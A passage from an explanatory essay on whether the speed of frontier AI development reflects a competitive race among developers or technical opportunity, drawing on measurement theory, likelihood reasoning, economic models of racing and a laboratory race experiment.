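# Telling an AI race apart from fast progress driven by technical opportunity

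## Two explanations for fast AI progress and why speed alone cannot separate them

In an AI race, the companies or countries that build artificial intelligence (AI) hurry because their rivals do, and give up some safety to keep pace. People mostly use the phrase about frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train models at or near the highest capability available at the time. These companies release new models within weeks of one another and spend enormous sums on chips and data centres. A company with no rivals might hurry just as much if the technology were profitable, so this pace does not prove there is a race, although many commentators read it that way.

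The difference matters for policy because companies that move fast out of fear of their rivals already want an agreement that slows everyone, while companies that move fast because the technology allows it would have to give up money under the same agreement.

### Two accounts of the same pace

In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter on AI dangers, Grey and Segerie (2025) set out the racing explanation. One company shortens its safety testing to release sooner, which improves its expected market position and worsens everyone else's. Its competitors then shorten their testing to catch up. They all end up spending less on safety than they would like, in roughly the same market positions as before. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies similar reasoning to the United States and China. When each side places enormous value on reaching superintelligence first,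 the race would probably leave less time for alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend) and draw resources away from safety research.

The other explanation is that AI is moving fast because the technology had a large stock of unused potential, which developers are now drawing down. Second Thoughts' essay *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) lists what was already in place before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Factories were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and those chips do the kind of arithmetic that language models need. Vast amounts of text existed in digital form. Most office work had long since moved from paper to computers, where software could take it over. The essay compares this with the World Wide Web, which spread so quickly in the 1990s because the computers, modems and telephone lines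 were already there.

The essay says that some companies race to beat the competition, while others are "just racing to rake in money as quickly as possible". The word "racing" therefore covers both explanations, and the research literature is no more consistent. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), which models two firms mathematically, uses "racing" to mean developing at top speed, whatever the motive. In Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), racing labs each choose their own pace and improve their odds of a commercial prize by arriving early. One expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, attributed severe harms to "bad competitive dynamics", which included cutting corners on safety, pressure to deploy and pressure to go faster.

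### Racing as a comparison between two worlds

A testable definition of racing has to compare what a developer does with what it would do if the technology were the same but its rivals were slower or absent. The developer is racing if it goes faster and takes less care over safety than it would in that case. Without this comparison, all fast development would count as racing, and there would be a race wherever the technology is good. For example, suppose a developer's nearest competitor were suddenly two years behind, while the developer's own chips, training methods and customers stayed the same. If the developer would carry on exactly as before, it is not racing, however fast it moves.

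Studies need to estimate the rival effect, which is the part of a developer's speed or safety effort that would change if its rivals behaved differently and nothing else changed. Safety effort means the time, staff and computing power a developer spends on finding and reducing dangers, and its willingness to delay for that purpose. Nobody can observe how the same developer would have acted if its rivals had been slower, so every study needs a stand-in for that case.

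This definition of racing has two parts, a response to rivals and a loss of safety, and either can occur without the other. Suppose a competitor launches a strong coding model. In response, a developer moves engineers over from a video product, rents more chips and releases its own coding model a month early, but still runs every safety test it had planned, with the same staff and the same number of days. The competitor's launch affected the developer's speed but not its testing. Conversely, a developer with no competitor in sight may skip tests to save money.

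Grey and Segerie point out that drug companies compete hard and feel great pressure to reach the market early, yet rarely race to the bottom on safety, because regulators reject poorly tested drugs, injured patients sue, and doctors prefer medicines with a track record. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that competition does not always reduce safety, since liability, coordination and the commercial value of a reliable product can all change the outcome, and that any claimed effect on evaluation or release dates must be shown in the particular setting. According to *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), behavioural research on contests also finds that competitive pressure can encourage riskier choices, but that the effect depends on context.

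The two parts are easy to separate over a single launch but harder to separate over years. In Gan's model, every lab puts 5% of its computing power into safety research whether it races or not, yet racing is still far more dangerous. Safety knowledge builds up month by month, so a lab that moves faster reaches each dangerous level of capability after fewer months of safety research. A steady safety budget is therefore weak evidence that speed did not reduce safety, which is why willingness to delay counts as part of safety effort.

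### What economists mean by opportunity

Economists who study innovation have long used the term "technological opportunity." Jaffe (1986), in *Technological Opportunity and Spillovers of R&D*, defined it as differences between technical areas in the cost and difficulty of innovating that come from outside the firm, such as from the nature of the technology or the state of science at the time. A slightly wider definition is more useful for AI, because investors act on returns as well as on technical ease. Here, technical opportunity means how much progress or profit a given amount of research effort, computing power or money yields at a given time.

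*On the Sources and Significance of Interindustry Differences in Technological Opportunities* (Klevorick, Levin and colleagues, 1993) distinguishes three sources of technological opportunity: advances in scientific understanding and technique, advances from other industries and institutions, and feedback from an industry's own progress. AI has drawn on all three. Researchers found better training methods, the games industry paid for the chips, and AI tools now help write the next generation of AI software. Using a survey of industrial research, Klevorick and colleagues found that differences in opportunity are an important part of why some industries do so much more research than others. A huge research budget may therefore reflect technical opportunity rather than fear of rivals.

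Many companies can also enter the same field at the same time because each has noticed the same returns, without watching the others. Jaffe used patents to sort 573 American manufacturing firms into technical fields, once for 1965 to 1972 and again for 1973 to 1978. About a third of the firms changed field between the two periods, and they tended to move toward more profitable fields.

Applying Jaffe's work to AI raises two difficulties in separating a race from technical opportunity. First, Jaffe assumed that opportunity changes slowly, over years, so a researcher can treat it as fixed. In AI it changes quickly. Second Thoughts estimates that the cost of a given level of capability falls about tenfold a year. Second, rivals' research affects a firm in two ways at once. It supplies ideas that make the firm's own research more productive, and it takes away customers. Jaffe found signs of both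 effects and wrote that the available data could not distinguish them.

The same thing happens whenever an AI company launches a model that works unexpectedly well. Competitors now face a stronger rival, and they have also learned that the approach works. If they speed up, they may be acting partly out of fear of the rival and partly on what they learned. Only the fear counts toward the rival effect, because the definition holds the technology fixed, including what developers know about it.

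### Why both explanations can be true

The two explanations can both be true. Better technology makes leading the market more valuable, which gives each company more reason to worry about losing the lead. Gan's model includes this link. The extra incentive a lab gets from arriving a month before its rivals grows with the size of the commercial prize relative to everything else the lab stands to earn, and falls to zero if the prize does.

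How much of the pace of AI is due to rivals and how much to technology therefore depends on how the split is calculated. In an invented example, a developer with poor technology spends $10 billion a year on research if it is alone and $12 billion if it has a rival. With rich technology, it spends $40 billion alone and $60 billion with a rival. If we add the rival first and then improve the technology, the rival explains $2 billion of the rise from $10 billion to $60 billion, but if we improve the technology first, the rival explains $20 billion. Defining the rival effect with the technology as it actually stands removes the ambiguity and gives $20 billion. Under that definition, the effect can grow from one year to the next even if the companies have become no more aggressive.

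Technical progress can also weaken a race, depending on which parts of the technology improve. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two firms that choose how fast to develop when a disaster could end both firms' profits. Faster progress in safety makes them more likely to hold back together, as do a higher risk of disaster and more patience about future profits.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) compares a similar pair of firms with a monopolist, modeled as a firm whose rival never starts developing. The monopolist stops at the point where the risk of further progress would outweigh the earnings. Under competition, the leading firm always gets at least that far. In such a market, progress up to that point would have happened without competition, so only progress beyond it can be attributed to the rivalry.

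In Fudenberg and Koh's model, when the risk is low compared with the profit from going on, each firm prefers to continue regardless of what the other does. They describe this as the competitive motive dominating, which can easily mislead, because if a firm would continue either way, the rival effect on its decision to continue is zero. When the risk is high, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other stops, so the rival effect is as large as it can be. An outsider who saw two firms pressing ahead could not tell from that alone which situation they were in.

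### A third possibility: other people bear the danger

Developers might also hurry, or test too little, because much of the harm from an accident would fall on someone else. Economists call this kind of harm an externality. Gan uses the term "hazard externality" for the part of the danger from one developer's speed that falls on others, and that the developer therefore doesn't take into account.

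Gan's illustrative calculation shows that AI labs can move faster than their joint interest warrants even when they aren't racing. Three labs develop AI through a takeoff period, which begins with a model that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. The period lasts 18 months when the labs race and 69 months under a common rule that serves their joint interest. If arriving early no longer improves a lab's chance of the prize, it lasts 55 months. That is still 14 months shorter than under the common rule, because each lab counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds. Gan offers these figures as a scenario, not as estimates of real companies, and they depend heavily on the assumptions. The distinction between racing and undercounting shared risk does not depend on the exact numbers.

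The others harmed in Gan's model are the other labs. In reality they include the public, whose losses the model leaves out of the labs' calculations. Even a developer with no rivals would have reason to neglect those losses, so the problem is wider than competition. Grey and Segerie treat such indifference as a separate source of risk, with the Ford Pinto as one of their examples. Ford learned that the car's fuel tank could explode in rear-end collisions, calculated that lawsuits would cost less than a recall, and kept producing it. That decision can be explained without a rival's launch. Thin safety testing alone is therefore poor evidence of a race, and it becomes better evidence only if the testing gets thinner when rivals advance.

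### Borrowing from the theory of psychological tests

A count of model releases is a decent measure of speed. Whether it also measures racing is a question of construct validity, which is whether a measure captures what it is named for rather than something else that moves with it. The idea comes from psychology, where *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) argued that researchers need to examine construct validity whenever they have no fully adequate standard to check a test against. An employer can check a hiring test against later job performance, but there is no similar record of a person's anxiety or a company's rival effect.

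Their worked example closely fits the AI case. Suppose that people who score high on some test also sweat more at the palms when told that they have failed an examination, with a correlation of 0.50. (A correlation of 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.) The test may measure proneness to anxiety, but it may equally measure academic ambition, since ambitious students also dislike failing. Two further correlations support the anxiety explanation a little. The scores correlate 0.45 with other students' ratings of how tense the person is, and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale. The stronger evidence against ambition is that the scores have almost no relation to social class, career aims or values, which a measure of ambition should have. Release counts are ambiguous in the same way as sweating palms, because at least two different causes can produce them.

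Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, named the two halves of this reasoning. Convergent validation checks that a measure agrees with independent measures of the same thing. Discriminant validation checks that it differs from measures of other things, so a test can fail by agreeing with those too closely. Their classic example of such a failure is a test of social intelligence that the psychologist R. L. Thorndike examined in 1936. Its section on sense of humour correlated 0.31 with its section on recognising mental states, but 0.48 with the comprehension section of an ordinary test of mental alertness. The social intelligence it was meant to measure therefore looked much like general ability.

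Most of the popular indicators of an AI race would have the same problem. Release frequency presumably rises when companies respond to each other, but it should also rise whenever chips get cheaper or a better training method appears, so it can't distinguish a race from progress driven by technical opportunity. A good indicator would change when a rival's position changes, but not when only the technology improves.

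Campbell and Fiske warn that indicators can agree because they share a source. In one study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated 0.74, while two measures of courtesy, classmates' ratings and a word-association test, correlated only 0.13. The agreement between the ratings came mostly from the shared method. An analyst would make a similar mistake by treating agreement among releases per year, days between releases, and changes of leader on a benchmark table as independent confirmation, because all three come from the same release calendar.

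Cronbach and Meehl wanted to estimate a test's degree of validity rather than simply call it valid or invalid, and they showed how to put bounds on it. For example, a creativity test might correlate 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, which by definition has nothing to do with creativity. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation that the two tests have in common, so at least 16% of the variation in the creativity scores is irrelevant to creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires creativity, then tentatively at least 36% is relevant. The relevant share is therefore between 36% and 84%, and further studies can narrow the range. Evidence about rivals tends to come in the same form, with one kind of study giving a lower bound and another giving an upper bound.

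### How far one observation should move a belief

The likelihood ratio measures how well an observation distinguishes between the two explanations. It is the probability of the observation under one explanation divided by its probability under the other. Multiplying the starting odds by this ratio gives the new odds. The probabilities that follow are illustrative, and no study has measured them.

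An observer might start with even odds that a substantial rival effect exists, then see developers begin to release models faster. Improving technology would probably have brought faster releases anyway, so the observer might give them a probability of 0.9 if the effect exists and 0.8 if it does not. Dividing 0.9 by 0.8 gives a likelihood ratio of 1.125, which changes the even odds to 1.125 to 1. The faster releases therefore raise the probability of a substantial rival effect only from 50% to about 53%.

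By contrast, a developer might cut its safety testing just after a rival's surprise launch. The probability of this might be 0.3 if the rival effect exists, because many developers would hold firm even then, and 0.05 if it does not. The ratio is 6, so seeing the cut raises the probability of a rival effect from 50% to 86%. Even in a race, the cut is much less likely than the other observation, but it is far more informative because it would be so unlikely without the rival effect.

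The surprise matters because, if everyone saw the launch coming, the developer may have fixed its own timetable months earlier for other reasons. The 0.05 may also be too low. When rivals launch something every few weeks, almost any cut in testing will fall shortly after a launch. Raising the figure to 0.15 for this reason lowers the ratio to 2 and the final probability to 67%. If no cut follows the launch, the probability with the original 0.05 drops only to about 42%, since a cut was unlikely in either case.

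Many weak observations together provide less evidence than they seem to, because they are rarely independent. Ten accelerations, each with a ratio of 1.125, would together raise the probability to about 76% if they were independent. But a common shock, such as a new chip that reaches every developer in the same season, can produce all ten, and then they provide little more evidence than one.

A series of model releases in 2026 was striking but weak evidence of a race. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which scored above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on a widely used index. Within days, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which took the top place, and Google released new models too. Some commentators suspected that American companies hold back finished models so they can respond to a competitor. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) finds the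 sequence consistent with this strategy but finds no public evidence that confirms it. Training a frontier model takes longer than a few days, so Kimi K3 can at most have changed when an existing model was released and cannot have caused the research behind it.

By this standard, the signs that people cite most often are among the weakest.

| Sign | If rivals add a lot | If technical opportunity sets the pace | If developers neglect danger to others |
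|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent releases | Expected | Expected | Expected |
| Very large investment | Expected | Expected | Expected |
| Several developers release at about the same time | Expected, as they answer one another | Expected, after a common shock | No clear prediction |
| A developer with no close rival keeps up its speed | Unlikely | Expected | Expected |
| Safety testing is thin whatever rivals do | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Expected |
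| Safety testing shrinks just after a rival's surprise launch | Fairly likely | Unlikely, except by coincidence | Unlikely, except by coincidence |
| A developer slows down when its rivals do, with the technology unchanged | Expected | Unlikely | Unlikely |

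## Formal models of how fast developers would go without rivals

In a formal model, an economist can remove the rivals and keep the technology the same, but the result depends on assumptions about profits, danger and how much developers can see of one another. A model can therefore show how much rivals would affect the pace of development if its assumptions held, and which observations would reveal that effect, but it cannot show that real developers are racing.

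### Racing as lost safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of this kind. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses only its level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

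Suppose n teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that cuts its safety level s by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by µ, and a win is worth s × e more to it than a rival's win. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins now end in disaster slightly more often. The gain and loss balance when se/µ = 1/n, so each team chooses s = µ/(en), or total safety if µ/(en) exceeds 1. If µ and e are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2.

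In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team without rivals wins whatever it does, so it would choose total safety. All the danger therefore comes from rivalry, but only because a lone team in the model has no customers waiting and gains nothing by finishing early. The model leaves out technical opportunity, so it cannot separate the effects of opportunity from those of a race.

The model does yield a pattern one could look for. When every team knows the others' capabilities, the winner's safety equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity between teams, e, up to a maximum of 1. If e is 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, and one that is 0.6 ahead chooses 0.6. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extends the model to firms that promise in advance to donate part of any enormous profits. If the firms value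 the donations as highly as their own profits, pledging half the prize has the same effect as halving e, so the leader that is 0.3 ahead raises its safety from 0.3 to 0.6. The pledge doesn't change the technology, so the whole increase comes from weaker rivalry.

### The cost of one more month

Gan's model adds time to the problem. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to put into capability research throughout the takeoff period. A fixed 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. Halving the capability research share from 50% to 25% lengthens the period only from 18 months to 22.1 months, because the lab's stock of chips doubles every six months regardless of the share it chooses.

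Delay changes the danger in two opposite ways. Safety research continues in the meantime, so the lab reaches each later level of capability knowing more. It also spends longer running models that are already dangerous. When labs put half their computing power into research, the first effect lowers the cumulative hazard by about 10.8% for each month of delay and the second raises it by about 2.6%. The net reduction, which Gan calls the value of a month, is 8.3% after rounding. (These are percentages of a hazard rate added up over time. A cumulative hazard of 100% corresponds to a 63% probability of catastrophe.)

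A lab that waits a month receives its earnings a month later and becomes less likely to win the commercial prize that goes to the market leader. The calculation uses five quantities.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the main scenario |
|---|---|---|
| V | Value of a month, the fall in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay | 8.3% at a research share of 50% |
| N | Number of labs | 3 |
| r | Monthly discount rate, the cost of waiting a month for the same money | 0.25% |
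| π | The prize as a share of everything the labs stand to earn | 0.5 |
| κ | Strength of the contest, or how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of the prize | 0.075 |

A κ of 0.075 means that each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a given rival by about 1.08, and a year multiplies them by 2.5. A lab a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other has a 55% chance of winning the prize.

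When one lab waits, only its own models become safer. Those models produce 1/N of the industry's hazard, so waiting reduces the danger to the lab by V/N. The delay protects the other labs just as much, but the lab doesn't count that benefit.

The month costs r in discounting. It also lowers a level lab's chance of the prize by κ × (1/N) × (N − 1)/N, or about 1.7 percentage points from 33.3%. Because the prize is worth 1.5 times the lab's total expected earnings, the lower chance reduces those earnings by 2.5%, or κ(N − 1)π/N in symbols.

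The lab accepts the month if V/N is at least r + κ(N − 1)π/N. Multiplying both sides by N gives Gan's condition:

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

With the values in the table, the right-hand side is 8.3% a month, the sum of three terms. Discounting accounts for r, or 0.25%. The hazard externality accounts for (N − 1)r, or 0.5%, because a lab that ignores the protection it gives two other labs demands three times as much safety for each month of delay. The contest for the prize accounts for κ(N − 1)π, or 7.5%.

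Under a common rule that slows every lab equally, no lab loses ground to the others, and the labs count the whole reduction in hazard. They then accept any month of delay that lowers the hazard by at least r, or 0.25%. Each further month lowers it by less, so they keep slowing down until the reduction from another month falls to r.

| Situation | Hazard cut required for a month's delay | Share of computing power in research | Length of takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
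|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| The contest remains, but each lab counts all the hazard it adds | 2.75% | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| No contest, but each lab still ignores the danger to others | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A lab with no rivals would also take 69 months. Setting N to 1 in the formula leaves only r, because there is no contest and no other lab is exposed to the danger.

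### Why the contest has no single share of the blame

Moving from the race to the common rule lowers the probability of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. As with the split between rivals and technology, how much of that drop is due to the contest depends on which of the two causes one removes first.

If the contest is removed first, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the total reduction. If each lab first starts to count all the hazard it adds, the probability falls from 75% to 33%, and removing the contest then lowers it to 6%, so the contest accounts for only 39% of the reduction. Gan reports both figures and their average, 65%, and repeats the calculation for a scenario in which full-speed development carries a 25% probability of catastrophe.

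| Contest's share of the reduction | Danger at full speed 75% | Danger at full speed 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Contest removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two orders | 65% | 44% |

The contest and the lab's neglect of danger to others multiply each other's effects. The contest costs a lab 2.5% of its expected earnings for each month of delay, and this becomes 7.5% in the formula because the lab counts only a third of the safety that the delay brings. The 7.5% therefore cannot be divided cleanly between the two causes. Averaging the results of removing each cause first is a convention that gives both orders equal weight. The figures with the contest removed first come closest to the effect of rivals, because they leave the neglect of danger to others unchanged.

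### Why the result does not show that labs race

The 7.5% figure follows from an assumption about how fast labs race, so it is not an estimate of how much they care about winning. Gan assumed that racing labs put half their computing power into research, calculated that a month's delay would be worth 8.3% at that speed, and then chose the κ that would make labs refuse the delay. Gan attributed to the contest whatever part of the 8.3% discounting and the hazard externality could not explain, and acknowledges that the assumed speed largely determines the size of that part. Finding out whether real labs race would require measuring κ separately, for instance from evidence on whether labs benefit from being first.

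The model attributes to the contest whatever speed its other motives don't explain, so any motive it omits makes the contest look stronger. The most important omission is customer revenue. Labs in the model use computing power to serve customers but earn nothing from it, and a better AI model brings them no money until the takeoff period ends. This removes much of the ordinary reason to hurry and helps explain the odd result that labs without a contest devote only a third of one percent of their computing power to better AI models for more than four years.

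Suppose we change the formula slightly so that arriving first brings no prize, but each month of delay costs a lab 2.5% of its value in lost sales. The contest causes the same loss in Gan's scenario, so the lab faces the same requirement of 8.3%, puts the same half of its computing power into research and finishes in the same 18 months. An outsider could not tell the two labs apart by their speed, but they would respond differently to a common rule. If the sales didn't come at other labs' expense, the labs' joint interest would include them, and the rule would lengthen the period to only about 37 months instead of 69. Sales could also slow a lab down, since chips that serve paying customers are not available for research.

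Beliefs about danger are just as hard to separate from rivalry. The lower the assumed danger at full speed, the less a month's delay is worth and the less the contest explains. When the contest is removed first, its share of the reduction in risk is 91% at an assumed danger of 75%, 69% at 25%, 58% at 20% and 35% at 15%. The share reaches zero at an assumed danger of about 11.8%, and below that no contest strength fits the assumed speed. At 10%, for example, a month's delay is worth only 0.63%, which is less than the 0.75% that labs require even without a contest, so they would put more than half of their computing power into research anyway.

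A developer that fears a 75% chance of catastrophe and is desperate to win may move at the same pace as one that thinks the danger is about 12% and doesn't care who wins. Anyone who infers rivalry from speed therefore has to know what the developers believe. Surveys that Gan cites put the median AI researcher's estimate of the danger at 5% to 10%, which is low enough to make this a real problem, although the comparable figure should be higher because those estimates don't assume a full-speed takeoff.

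The risk of catastrophe slows developers only if they also believe that slowing down would make them safer. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), this risk enters every player's payoff in the same way, so it cancels out of the condition that determines when they deploy, and a worse catastrophe does not deter them. The risk does not cancel in Gan's model, because each lab removes part of the danger by delaying. A lab that expected its rivals to cause the catastrophe anyway would be closer to the first model.

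### Models in which progress itself pays

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* includes the motive that Gan leaves out. Each of the two firms earns profits throughout, and these profits grow at rate α as its own capability advances and shrink at rate β as its rival's does. Safety advances at a fixed speed g, a fraction of the fastest possible development speed. There is no danger while both firms keep level with safety, but once the leading firm gets ahead of it, both are exposed to disaster.

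In the paper's model, the outcome depends on how an "effective hazard" compares with two thresholds. The effective hazard is the constant risk of disaster that would cause the same loss from racing as the real risk, which may rise over time.

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and the firms cannot sustain a safe pace. This threshold is the growth in profits that each firm gives up if both slow down to the speed of safety. When the hazard is smaller than that, both firms earn more by racing together than by holding back together.
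- Above (1 − g)α, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, and holding back is. This threshold is the growth that a firm gives up by slowing down alone. When the hazard is larger, a firm in the lead gains by slowing for a while even against a rival that never slows.
- Between the two, the firms may either race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other.

The paper's example has α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, which puts the thresholds at 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9. Two level firms each earn 0.40 per unit of their initial profit if both hold back, and about 0.345 if both race. But if a firm with a small lead slows down while its rival keeps racing, it earns 0.340, slightly less than if it had raced. Both firms would prefer to hold back together, but neither gains by slowing down first.

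The middle range has a width of (1 − g)β, so it exists only because a rival's progress hurts the firm. As β approaches zero, the range disappears, and the firm's speed depends only on the danger and its own profits. Below the range, two firms at full speed are responding to technical opportunity, even if they talk about each other a lot. Inside it, the same firms with the same technology could go at either speed, and the rival effect accounts for the whole difference between the two speeds.

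Fierce competition does not necessarily make the rival effect large. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* places the final level of technology between a floor, where a monopolist would stop, and a ceiling, where a firm level with its rival would stop if it expected the rival to go no further. In the paper's example market, firms divide a prize according to how advanced their technology is. With the parameter values from the paper's charts and no contest over shares, the floor and ceiling are both 1.0. With a moderately strong contest, the floor is about 1.9 and the ceiling about 3.5, so the contest raises the final level by between 0.9 and 2.5.

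If profits instead take the form used in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the floor and ceiling always coincide. A rival's progress then cuts a firm's profits by some percentage but doesn't change the percentage gain from the firm's own next advance. Each firm is worse off with a competitor but stops at the same point as it would alone. Evidence that AI companies take customers from one another therefore doesn't by itself show that they speed each other up.

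That result requires each firm to see at once when the other stops. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a danger so high that both firms would stop immediately if they could see each other do so. If each firm learns of the other's stop only after a long enough delay, racing until disaster also becomes an equilibrium. In their numerical example, the average delay must exceed 15 units of time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* contains a similar result for the gap between building a model and deploying it publicly. A firm that speeds up in secret builds a lead before its rival can respond. When danger is low, the firms cannot hold back however short the gap is, and when it is high, they can hold back whatever the gap. At most levels in between, they can do so only if the gap is short enough.

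Armstrong and colleagues found that information made the race more dangerous, because the teams in their model choose their safety level once and cannot respond to each other. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners, but it never sees the rival hold back.

### More firms do not always mean a faster race

In Gan's main scenario, labs move faster when they have more rivals. To accept a month's delay, a lab requires a hazard cut of 5.0% when there are two labs, 8.3% when there are three and 10.6% when there are four. The takeoff period shrinks from 27.7 months to 18 and then 14.6. But this assumes that the number of labs doesn't affect the industry's total hazard at a given speed. If each additional lab brings its own hazard, the part of the required cut that is due to competition peaks at three labs, and each lab may slow down as more enter. The total danger still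 rises in Gan's calculations, because there are more labs to cause it.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In their model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts it toward speed and makes catastrophe more likely. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) to do them more harm than good. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three work, Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. This is a clear case of racing, because technical opportunity alone would give such a firm no reason to continue.

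In this model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the danger depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, because the firms can then afford both speed and safety. Heavy spending can therefore go with either more care or less.

In other models, more competition can make developers more cautious. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) studies players who choose how far to push an unsafe activity when crossing an unknown threshold would destroy them all. The danger comes from having at least two competitors, but adding more makes everyone less reckless. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that rivalry can even slow deployment. First-mover advantages can push firms to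 release too early, but a firm may also hold back to learn from what happens to its rivals' systems. Comparing periods with many and few AI developers would therefore be a poor test of racing, since either result would fit some model of rivalry.

### What one would expect to see

Better tests use cases where the rivals or the prize change but the technology stays the same. In those cases, the models' predictions differ depending on whether there is a contest.

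| Change | With a contest | Without a contest |
|---|---|---|
| One of three labs almost stops its research | The other two cut their research share from 50% to 35% (Gan) | They carry on as before |
| One lab slows down slightly | The others may slow down, speed up or carry on as before (Gan) | They carry on as before |
| The leader's advantage over the second team grows | The leader takes more care (Armstrong and colleagues) | The leader takes the same care |
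| Firms promise to share the winner's profits | They take more care (Bova and colleagues) | They take the same care |
| Firms reveal unreleased models sooner | Holding back becomes easier at intermediate danger (*Cooperating against Catastrophe*) | It makes no difference |

In Gan's model, a rival's slowdown changes how much a lab gains from its own speed, but the direction depends on the size of the prize. The other labs slow down if the prize is large and speed up if it is small. Gan's main scenario lies exactly on the boundary between these cases, where labs don't respond to a small change. A researcher studying real developers in that situation would see no reaction to a rival's minor delay, even though the contest supplies nine-tenths of the hurdle. A clear reaction is therefore evidence for a contest, but the lack of one is only weak evidence against it. Large changes in a rival's position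 are far more informative than small ones.

UChicago Harris reports a firmer prediction from Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn that competitors should slow down when one firm credibly commits to more safety and a slower pace. In Gan's model, the other labs slow down only partway. When one of the three labs drops to the pace of the common rule, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three.

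The column for a world without a contest also depends on assumptions. In Gan's model each lab adds a separate danger, so without a prize a lab has no reason to care how fast the others go. In both of Fudenberg and Koh's papers only the leading firm's capability creates danger, so a firm that trails a reckless leader gains no safety by slowing down. If the leader slows, that firm might slow too, simply because its own restraint now improves safety.

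A real slowdown can also give other labs new information about the danger. If one lab stops because it has found something alarming in its own model, another may stop because it now believes the technology is more dangerous. From outside, this looks the same as two labs that were only waiting for each other to stop. A slowdown with a cause unrelated to the danger, such as a chip shortage at one company, would be a cleaner test of whether rivalry drives the pace.

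## Laboratory experiments in which the technology is held fixed

When a real developer speeds up after a rival's launch, it may also have learned something about the technology from that launch. In a laboratory game, the experimenter sets the gain from a fast move and tells every player in advance, so players learn nothing about the technology from a rival's move. If that move makes a player hurry, the player must be responding to the rival, since technical opportunity has not changed. The experimenter can also assign conditions at random, which is not possible with companies like OpenAI or Google. The drawback is that the players are ordinary people competing for small sums under invented rules.

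### A race with safe and unsafe moves

Fernández Domingos and Han's *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* describes a game built to resemble an AI race. The researchers recruited people online, paired them at random and had each play a company competing for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose simultaneously between Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

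Unsafe moves also earned more points immediately. If both players chose Safe in a round, each earned 1 point, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. However, players who won or tied the race risked a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in it. The probability of a setback grew with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. A winner in the 60% group who had chosen Unsafe half the time therefore had a 30% chance of losing everything.

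Two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 points each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect 61 each in the 10% group, but only 27 in the 60% group and 7 in the 90% group. Even so, from the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% in each of the other two.

The researchers registered their main predictions before collecting data, and the results did not support them. They expected less Unsafe play at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but found no difference. They also expected a person's general taste for risk, measured with a choice among gambles, to predict Unsafe play, but it did not.

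The researchers added the 10% group later, after the first results had surprised them. Its players chose Unsafe more often, but they may also have been different kinds of people. About 69% of them came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group. After the researchers controlled for nationality, age, sex and willingness to take risks, the difference in Unsafe choices was no longer statistically significant.

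### How players responded to their rivals

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. Exploratory results are weaker evidence than a successful prediction, because anyone who checks enough patterns will find some by chance.

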